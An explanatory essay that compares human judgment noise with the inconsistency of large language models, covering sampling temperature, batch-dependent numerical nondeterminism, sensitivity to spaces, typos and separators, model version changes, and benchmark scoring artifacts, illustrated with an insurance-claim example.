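# How Machine Inconsistency Differs in Kind from Human Judgment Noise

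## Human noise, machine inconsistency and what a difference in kind would be

Judgment noise is unwanted scatter in judgments that ought to be identical. For example, two doctors read the same scan and reach different diagnoses, or one judge gives different sentences on the same facts in different weeks. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made the term familiar and argues that courts, hospitals and companies have far more of it than they suspect.

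Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now make the same sort of judgments when they grade essays, screen job applications and assess claims. They too can give different answers to what is essentially the same question. Some writers, including Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in an essay on AI mistakes, think that machine errors follow a different pattern from human ones. That would be a difference in kind, meaning a difference in what triggers errors, who shares them, or who can foresee or notice them, rather than only in how often they occur.

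### One insurance claim, five assessors

Suppose five assessors at an insurance company independently value the same water-damage claim. The correct payment is 10,000 dollars. The assessors arrive at 9,000, 10,000, 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000.

Their average is 11,000, so their bias is plus 1,000. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, the part that does not cancel when someone averages them. The noise is the scatter of the five figures around their own average, and its usual measure is the standard deviation, here about 1,414 dollars. The two combine by a simple rule:

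$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

For the five assessors, the mean squared error is 3 million, of which bias contributes 1 million and noise 2 million. A company that removed all the noise but none of the bias would therefore cut its mean squared error by two thirds. Sibony and Sunstein point out that noise and bias enter the total error in the same way, even though only the benefit of reducing bias is obvious to most people.

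Noise has one practical advantage over bias, which is that nobody needs the right answer in order to measure it. Jason Collins explains the usual method. Take two judgments of one case and divide the gap between them by their average, so that prices of 200 and 400 dollars give 200/300, or about 66%. Then average that figure over every possible pair of judges. The five assessors score about 18%, and the company could find this out without ever learning that the claim was worth 10,000. (A real insurer that ran such a check found about five times the noise it had expected.)

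Human judgments vary both between people and within one person over time. Sibony and Sunstein divide the variation between people into level noise, where one judge is generally harsher than another, and pattern noise, where two judges would rank the same cases differently. In a sentencing study they cite, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Variation within one person is called occasion noise, and it can arise because a judge is tired one day and rested the next. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman gives the example of sentences that vary with the outside temperature and are harsher on hot days.

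### How a language model produces a judgment

Now let a language model value the claim. The software first cuts the text of the claim into tokens, chunks that are often a word with its leading space, and turns each into numbers. The model, a very large set of learned weights, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula converts the scores into probabilities:

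$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

Suppose the next token in an answer is an amount in thousands, and only three tokens are possible: "12" with a score of 2, "11" with 1.5 and "9" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.5, they are about 72%, 27% and 1%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of "12" approaches 100%. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

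The judgment comes at the end of a chain of draws, each of which depends on the ones before it. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so thousands of draws may precede the figure the insurer sees. A different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different amount.

An insurer usually runs more than one such process at a time. Each is a copy of the model, and all copies of the same version have the same learned weights. Five offices using that version therefore have something closer to one assessor at five desks than to the five separate assessors in the example.

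### Four sources of variation

The most obvious source of machine inconsistency is sampling noise, the variation between runs of one model on an identical prompt caused by the random choice of the next token. In principle, a user can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, or make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *Predictable outputs*, a guide from the language-model vendor Cohere, says that two consecutive requests with the same seed yield the same tokens.

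Some leading models now restrict or drop the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning is switched off; otherwise the request fails. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can reject requests that set it. An insurer using one of these models with reasoning on must accept sampling noise or average it out by asking several times.

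Even at zero temperature, the answers would not have been fully repeatable, as Anthropic says in its software documentation. Horace He worked out why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. His explanation begins with rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

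The order in which the software adds numbers depends on how many other people are using the service. A server gathers requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. To keep the whole chip busy, the software splits up its sums differently for small batches than for large ones, and each way of splitting gives slightly different rounding. The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs, but no single user can see or control what the others are asking, so the answer seems to that user to vary for no reason.

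Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, which is a reason not to read the 80 texts as 80 different judgments. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, up from 26 seconds without them.

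Rounding can nevertheless change whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This is the most striking figure in the study, partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

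The study also gives an example in which the model's top choice changed between runs. In one run, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that token. Rounding can change the choice only when tokens are nearly tied, but a long chain of reasoning contains many near-ties. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the usual 16-bit formats, the variation almost vanished.

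The two accounts disagree on one detail, which is why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, the order in which parallel processes on the chip happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip with the same data, gives identical results to the last bit. Its own intervention is good evidence that batch size is the cause, since fixing the order across batch sizes removed all the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different designs of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism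 Across GPU Architectures* (2026) solves this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every chip rounds in the same way. Numerical variation is therefore a solved problem for anyone who controls the hardware and will accept slower service, but customers who buy answers over the internet usually can't choose either the hardware or the slower mode.

Changing the prompt can change a model's answer even when every computation is exactly repeatable. A meaning-preserving change, such as an extra space or a different separator, leaves the question and its right answer the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers vary under such changes. The model receives the meaning of a claim only through tokens, and an extra space can alter those tokens.

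*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often language models used as judges changed their verdicts when surface noise was added to the text. The judges had to pick one of two options or neither, and the study tested five types of noise, such as social-media fillers. The models that the researchers ran themselves used greedy decoding, so any change in their verdicts had to come from the changed text. A Llama model changed its verdict in about 12% of cases when the fillers were discourse particles from several varieties of English. Each type of noise on its own changed about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts. More recent or larger judges tended to change their verdicts less often. Fillers are a less clear example of an irrelevant change than a stray space, since a human reader might take them as a hint about the writer, but they do not alter which option is right.

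The last source is a change of model version. Human staff also turn over, but seldom all on one day. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises customers to test replacements well before then. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, the company announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. An insurer that had tuned its claim forms to the older model had two months to test them on the newer one. The way text is split into tokens can also change. Claude Haiku 5.5 breaks the same text into more tokens than its predecessor did. Providers can also update a model without renaming it, and Cohere warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed".

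### The claim that algorithms are free of noise

The literature on human noise recommended algorithms as a cure. Sibony and Sunstein call them "noise-free" because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) writes, "Algorithms eliminate noise". *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, attributes the success of an algorithm for bail decisions to its being less biased than judges and "not at all noisy".

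The claim holds for the algorithms these authors mostly had in mind. A bail formula takes a fixed list of facts about the defendant and the charge and returns a number. It involves no random draw, and a stray space in the file is not part of its input.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony said that the machine would give the same judgments "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". Sampling noise in language models contradicts this claim, because a deliberate random draw produces different outputs from the same input. Numerical effects also contradict it at temperature zero, on a smaller scale. Version changes do not, strictly speaking, because they change the algorithm.

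Prompt changes can defeat the purpose of "same inputs, same outputs" without violating it. Two versions of a form that differ by a space are different inputs, so a model can value them differently and still satisfy the rule. The purpose, however, was to ensure that two people with the same damage receive the same payment. A formula ensures this because it uses only the facts that somebody decided in advance should count. A language model processes the whole text, and nothing guarantees that it will give the irrelevant parts no weight.

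Part of the promise holds. Sibony also said that with an algorithm there would be "no difference between your judgments and my judgments", and copies of one model do have no level noise or pattern noise. Suppose all five offices in the insurance example use copies of one model at temperature zero, with the numerical variation fixed. The claim arrives in the usual format and every copy estimates 12,000. The noise score is 0%, and the whole error of 2,000 is bias. Then somebody adds a blank line to the form and every copy estimates 9,000. The noise score is still 0%, and the bias is now minus 1,000. Across both formats, however, the answers differ by 3,000 dollars for no good reason, which is noise by any definition. Whether this error counts as bias or noise depends on which judgments one averages. The same question arises in principle with human assessors, but a blank line would have to shift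 all five assessors' estimates together.

### Three tests

That example suggests a difference in kind, but its numbers are invented, so it proves nothing about real models or people. Three tests can determine whether each alleged difference is one of kind.

The test of structure is whether the errors have the same triggers, are shared by the same sort of group, and are as easy to foresee or notice. Sampling noise is a weak candidate for a difference in kind because separate runs vary independently, much as one assessor's good and bad days are independent of another's. The result looks like occasion noise. Numerical variation is similar, since a busy server is as irrelevant to the claim being assessed as hot weather is to a judge's sentence. Prompt changes and version changes are stronger candidates because they can affect every copy of a model at once. But people share errors too. In the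 McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony gives the example of a kitchen renovation, where everyone underestimates how long the work will take. Shared errors among copies of a model would therefore show a difference in kind only if they occurred in cases where people's errors scatter, or followed from features that people disregard.

The test of remedies is whether the remedies for human noise also work on machines. The main remedy is averaging independent judgments. The five human assessors average 11,000, which is closer to the truth than two of them were alone, and adding more assessors would keep reducing the noise in the average. Averaging five runs of a model reduces sampling noise in the same way. It doesn't remove the effect of the blank line, because five runs that all give 12,000 still average 12,000. Averaging over both formats would give 10,500, but someone has to know or guess that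 the format needs varying. If a remedy fails on machines for a reason like this, and not just because there is more error to remove, that is evidence of a difference in kind.

The test of equal error rates is whether the gap would remain if models erred as rarely as people, which matters because models are improving. If the only problem were that a Llama judge flips on 12% of cases, a judge that flips on 2% would already remove most of it, and the next version might remove the rest. Suppose instead that a hundred insurers each wrongly reject 2% of valid claims. If each relies on its own assessor, and the assessors err independently, a claimant wrongly rejected by one insurer has a 98% chance of being accepted by the next. If all hundred use copies of one model that reads the claim the same way each time, they all reject that claimant, even though the total number of wrong rejections is the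 same as with independent assessors.

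## Why models react to spaces, separators and typing errors

### From one space to a different answer

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question with options A to D and ends with "Answer:". Software records the model's choice as whichever of the four letters is most probable as the next token. Then someone edits the prompt and leaves a space after the colon. The two prompts look identical on a screen, and the right answer to both is, say, D.

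A space changes the tokens a model receives, because most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) attach a space to the word after it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, trace this to how developers build a vocabulary. The developers' software first splits its training text just before each space, so the tokens it learns can begin but not end with a space. The letter D therefore has two tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that in Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, "D" is number 35 and "D" with a leading space is number 423. The two numbers are unrelated, so the model has to learn from examples that both tokens mean the same thing.

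When the prompt ends with the colon, the colon is the last token and the natural continuation is token 423. Adding a trailing space makes a lone space the last token, so the continuation has to be token 35.

The difference then spreads through the computation. The list of numbers for each token passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, giving some more weight than others. After the last layer, the model computes the scores for the next token from the list at the last position. That position holds a colon in one prompt and a space in the other, so every score can differ. In an invented example, D scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8 after the colon, which gives D a probability of 55% and B 45% if they are the only two options. After the space, D scores 1.8 and B scores 1.9, so B leads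 by 52.5% to 47.5%, and under greedy decoding the answer changes from D to B.

The effect can occur even when the top probabilities aren't close. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave "one" a probability of 98% and completed the proverb. When they added a trailing space, the probability of "one" fell to 0.00005%, and the model continued with "ills of the world are seen". The tokenizer normally merges the space before "one" into the same token as the word, so a separate space token almost never precedes "one" in the training data. The trailing space is therefore evidence against the right continuation.

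Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem, because the prompt stops partway through a token. In English, people can avoid it by following the standard advice not to end a prompt with a space. In Chinese, German and program code, even a prompt that ends on a complete word can stop partway through a token. When Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, ending at such a point, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better. An exact method that considers every token sequence compatible with the typed text brought accuracy on the task to 100%. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks, takes the simpler precaution of moving any space at the end of the prompt into the answer.

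The effect is much smaller on ordinary test questions than in the proverb. *Mind the Gap* ran 15 open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with the space either in the prompt or joined to the answer letter. Joining it to the letter raised every model's accuracy, by between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the same Qwen model gained more than 11 points. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, its gap on MMLU shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant, presumably because the model had already reached its answer before writing the letter.

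A trailing space slightly changes the text, so these results don't show that the tokens alone are responsible. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, kept every character of the prompt and changed only how it was split into tokens, for instance by feeding the model "prob" and "able" instead of the single token "probable". This shifted the internal numbers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. In most layers the shift shrank a great deal during training but did not disappear, and it still affected the output: the model solved some programming problems only when the prompt was split in an unusual way. So a model has to learn that different splits of a text are equivalent, and it learns this only partly.

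### What a typing error does to the tokens

A typing error has a similar effect in the middle of the prompt. The tokenizer has no single token for "meltde", so it splits the word into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words whole. They altered one word in ten. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. With fillers, it was 84.0%.

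This seems to conflict with *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, where fillers changed some of the judges' verdicts. The tasks differ, but both results could hold even on a single task, because accuracy stays the same if equal numbers of answers become correct and incorrect.

Two experiments by Zhu and colleagues help explain why typing errors lower accuracy. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B solved 95 of 100 clean problems and 93 when some words were replaced with homophones, which are wrong words but familiar tokens. When letters were swapped instead, it solved 79. In the second, the team padded problems with irrelevant sentences and swapped letters either in the relevant part or in the padding. Errors in the relevant part lowered the score by 21 points, compared with 2.5 for errors in the padding. Fragments of the misspelled words drew attention away from other words in both cases, so this diversion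 alone does not explain the loss. The diversion is harmful when the model needs the damaged word and cannot recover it from the rest of the text.

Some of the accuracy loss occurs because typing errors change the problem itself. If an error turns 14 into 41, no reader could tell what the original number was. In a sample of problems that the models had solved in their clean form, 77% of the answers became wrong when an error hit a number. When the errors missed the numbers, 33% became wrong, which is still high, and only these cases clearly preserve the problem's meaning. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. In the main experiment, swapped letters cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a separate controlled comparison on 500 of the problems, at the same nominal error rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

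The evidence on whether larger models cope better with typing errors is mixed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that errors in 20% of characters changed 16% of the answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% of the answers from one with 9 billion. *LANTERN* (2026) finds no clear relation between size and robustness. Accuracy on clean text does not predict robustness either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting user requests into categories, and typing errors lowered one Qwen model's score by 1.3 points and its more accurate predecessor's by 11.7. Writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm, so models do ignore some changes of form.

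### Formats and separators

Most early evidence of prompt sensitivity came from changes to prompt layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a grammar to define which formats count as equivalent, so that they can be compared without the objection that the meaning has changed.

In this grammar, a prompt consists of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar allows changes to the separators, to the spacing between fields, to the capitals in a descriptor and to the way a list numbers its options, so that (A) can become [A]. It does not allow changes of wording. Two formats are equivalent if they combine the same descriptors by the same rules. "Passage: ..." and "PASSAGE: ..." are equivalent, whereas "Text: ..." would be a different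 prompt. For a set of equivalent formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a data set $\mathcal{D}$ and an accuracy $m$, sensitivity is the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

The team drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification tasks. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Later work usually quotes the largest spread, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but that is the extreme among many combinations of task and model. In a larger search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Ten formats are a small sample of those a user might choose, so the true spread on a given task is probably larger than measured.

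The choice of format also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

Many prompts show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. The gap in MMLU scores between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the character, they could put any of the models they compared in first place.

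Larger models were no more consistent. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, from 78.59% with "@" to 32.97% with "?".

GPT-4o's average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its score with the question mark was 36 points below that average, and this one result accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o was therefore much steadier across the other 29 characters than the headline range suggests. A careful user would be unlikely to put a question mark between examples, but might use the hash sign or "&", which also did badly with some of the open models.

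Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention mechanism. They used a task in which the model has to look up an entry among the examples, which makes it clear which tokens matter. With a good separator, the model's attention weights on those tokens were significantly higher. This fits the account of how a stray space affects the answer, since the separator is itself a token and changes how the model processes everything after it. However, the result is a correlation and doesn't explain why one character works better than another. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. Much of the problem seems to have been that the model could not identify where one example ended and the next began.

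### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A spread compares the best and worst averages, and it does not show how often the answer to a given question changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, whose latest version dates from October 2026, measured this directly. They took standard benchmarks, made many altered versions of each question, and recorded whether the model was right each time. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

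$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much questions differ in difficulty after averaging over each question's versions. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question.

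Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each, and gets the first right in all four versions and the second in two. It is right six times out of eight, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The success rates for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions, $V_{\text{item}}$, is 0.0625. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the average, $V_{\text{prompt}}$, is 0.125. Two thirds of the total variance therefore comes from the prompt, a share that *Brittlebench* calls the brittleness score.

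The share was roughly half for the open-weight models and above 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5 from OpenAI. These shares are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement, because twice $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the probability that the model gets one of two randomly drawn versions of a question right and the other wrong. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a share of 25% means that its results on two versions differ about 9% of the time, and a share of 50% means they differ about 19% of the time.

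The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two commercial models lost with each change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. A negative number means a gain. On the unaltered questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common small words left out | 4.6 | 8.3 |
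| Runs of extra spaces in the text | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Words split in two | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Line breaks at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrase (worst of three kinds) | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Adding five spaces before and after the text, a test relevant to the example that opened this section, did not lower the scores of Claude or GPT-5, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by 6.3 points. One probable reason Claude and GPT-5 were unaffected is that chat software puts marker tokens between the user's text and the answer, so the answer no longer directly follows the stray space. Quotation marks lowered the scores of some open models far more, by up to 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

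The typing errors and extra spaces were heavy. By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for typing errors, a much higher rate than in most people's email. Romanou and colleagues checked that the questions remained answerable. They barred typing errors from equations, and according to a model judge that agreed with human annotators in 94% of cases, the changes destroyed necessary information in only 5 of 2,400 samples. The size of the losses is also uncertain. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.2 that reflects which benchmarks happen to be in the set.

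Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. Three of the most damaging changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without it and 2.38 points with it, so reasoning reduced the loss by about 15%. Another model also rated the quality of the written reasoning lower when the prompts were altered, which may be why the benefit was so small.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any sampling noise ends up in $V_{\text{prompt}}$, and the true share due to prompts may be lower than reported. They ran Claude at temperature zero, which leaves little room for sampling noise, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and may have contributed more. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every change in wording or internal spacing, including paraphrases that barely affected Claude. Repeated runs of the unaltered prompts would show how much of this loss is a reaction to the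 prompt. The measure also understates the effect of prompts in one respect, because it counts only right and wrong answers and so misses every case in which a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of typing errors on GPT-5.4, one of the stronger models released since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When neighbouring-key errors altered one word in ten, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 with it. Small open models lost between 11 and 15 points in the same test. GPT-5.4 did better on swapped letters, losing 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it, whereas the small models lost 13 to 17. Reasoning increased GPT-5.4's losses, but *Brittlebench* found the opposite for Claude. The GPT-5.4 result is based on 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between 9.3 and 14.7 points is about 22 questions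 out of 400. That is enough to doubt that reasoning solves the problem, but not enough to conclude that reasoning generally makes it worse.

### Unstable answers or rigid scoring

Much of this evidence depends on how a program scores the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scoring often causes the apparent sensitivity to format. A common method takes the option letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. If the prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is" or with the text of the option, all the letters have low probabilities and their ranking may mean little. The program then marks the model wrong even when it would have given the right answer in its own words. A format that makes this more likely therefore makes the model appear less competent.

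To test this, they wrote 12 templates that differed in instruction wording and answer format, and ran seven models on six benchmarks. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods and by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the model judge. The rankings of the four open models were also much more stable under the model judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the program's results were about as stable as the judge's, so the stability does not depend on using a model as judge.

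This is a serious objection to the older results. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the valid options, a kind of method that Hua and colleagues criticise. GPT-4o's 33% with a question mark is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it is hard to believe that one character removed most of the model's knowledge of 57 subjects. *Brittlebench* let models write out their answers and then extracted the final letter, but faulty extraction may have affected its results too. Claude's accuracy on unaltered questions was 78.6% in the main results and 92.0% in the comparison of reasoning methods, which left out questions where the program could not find an answer. The same three changes lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 in that comparison. The two analyses also seem to weight the benchmarks differently,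 so faulty extraction may explain only part of the gap.

However, the objection does not show that the answers themselves are stable, because the standard deviation of 0.005 measures only how much average accuracy varies between templates. Suppose one template gets questions 1 to 80 right out of 100 and another gets questions 11 to 90 right. Both score 80%, so the standard deviation between them is zero, but their results differ on 20 questions.

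Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same across all 12 for 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was the same for only 52%, so the answers to nearly half of those questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. They cite these figures as evidence that templates have "minimal impact", which is hard to accept for GPQA. However, agreement across all 12 templates is a strict requirement, since one odd result breaks it.

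Another statistic in the same data avoids that problem. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the templates agree on every question. For answers marked right or wrong under $n$ templates, it converts exactly into the brittleness score:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The kappas for the six benchmarks lie between 0.67 and 0.79, which gives prompt shares of 19% to 30%. Although Hua and colleagues set out to show that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact, these shares are close to the figure of more than 25% that *Brittlebench* reports for commercial models. Rigid scoring cannot explain them, because human annotators marked the answers. The shares are well below the one half that *Brittlebench* found for open-weight models, even though three of the six come from an open-weight model, Gemma 2. Rigid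 scoring may account for some of that difference, but so may the type of prompt change, because Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and did not insert typing errors or stray spaces.

Rigid scoring can also cause problems outside the laboratory. If an insurer's software is built to read a bare number and a new separator leads the model to write a sentence, the software may misread a correct valuation, and the claimant gets no benefit from the model's being right. Better software can fix the misreading, but not the cases where the model's answer really changes. After switching to a new template, the insurer could see the same overall rejection rate and not notice that it now rejects some claimants it would have paid under the old one.

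## Whether people ignore the same features

The claim of a difference in kind is that some changes shift models' answers but not people's. Supporting it requires evidence that stray spaces and typing errors don't change people's answers, as well as evidence that models react to them.

People may ignore a feature for two reasons. They may not notice when it changes. A space at the end of a prompt is invisible on a screen, so we don't need an experiment to know that it can't affect a human reader. Or they may notice the change and still answer as before, as most of us would expect if a form printed its options in capital letters. That expectation needs to be tested by experiment, and often nobody has done so.

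Expectations of this kind have failed before. Some researchers had found that models did well on tasks even when the instructions were irrelevant or misleading, and took this as a sign that models do not read instructions as people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people the same kinds of instructions. People also ignored the irrelevant instructions and did well, but unlike the models, they faithfully followed the misleading ones, so the supposed difference held only for misleading instructions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) describes a similar correction to an earlier comparison of reading comprehension, in which people outperformed models while free to look back at the text. When the question appeared on its own after the text, human accuracy fell below that of GPT-4.

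### Survey questions with scrambled words

Survey researchers have spent decades cataloguing changes to a question that shift people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used this catalogue to check whether the same changes shift models' answers in the same direction. They took opinion questions from a large American survey panel and altered them in five ways known to affect people:

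- rewording a question so that it invites agreement, because people tend to agree;
- asking whether something should be forbidden instead of whether it should be allowed, because people are more reluctant to forbid;
- reversing the options, because people favour those near the top of a written list;
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option;
- removing or adding the middle option.

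They also damaged the spelling of the original questions in three ways that they expected people to ignore. One version replaced letters at random, another swapped letters inside longer words, and the last shuffled all the inner letters, as in "pvarite citziens". In total, there were 2,578 pairs of questions, 739 for the five biases and 1,839 for the damaged spelling. Nine models answered each version 50 times at a temperature of 1. A model that behaved like a person would shift its answers in the known direction on the five biases but not when only the spelling changed.

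Every model shifted significantly on damaged spelling in at least one test, and none reproduced all five human biases. Each model had 12 distinct spelling tests in the full results, because two of the five biases used the same original questions. Llama 2 13B shifted significantly in all 12, while Llama 2 70B, which the team considered the most human-like, did so in one. The paper's text gives a higher count for Llama 2 70B than its own table supports. Across all nine models, 57 of the 108 tests were significant. Training on human feedback seems to have made models more sensitive to spelling, since the chat version usually shifted further than its base model when both shifted.

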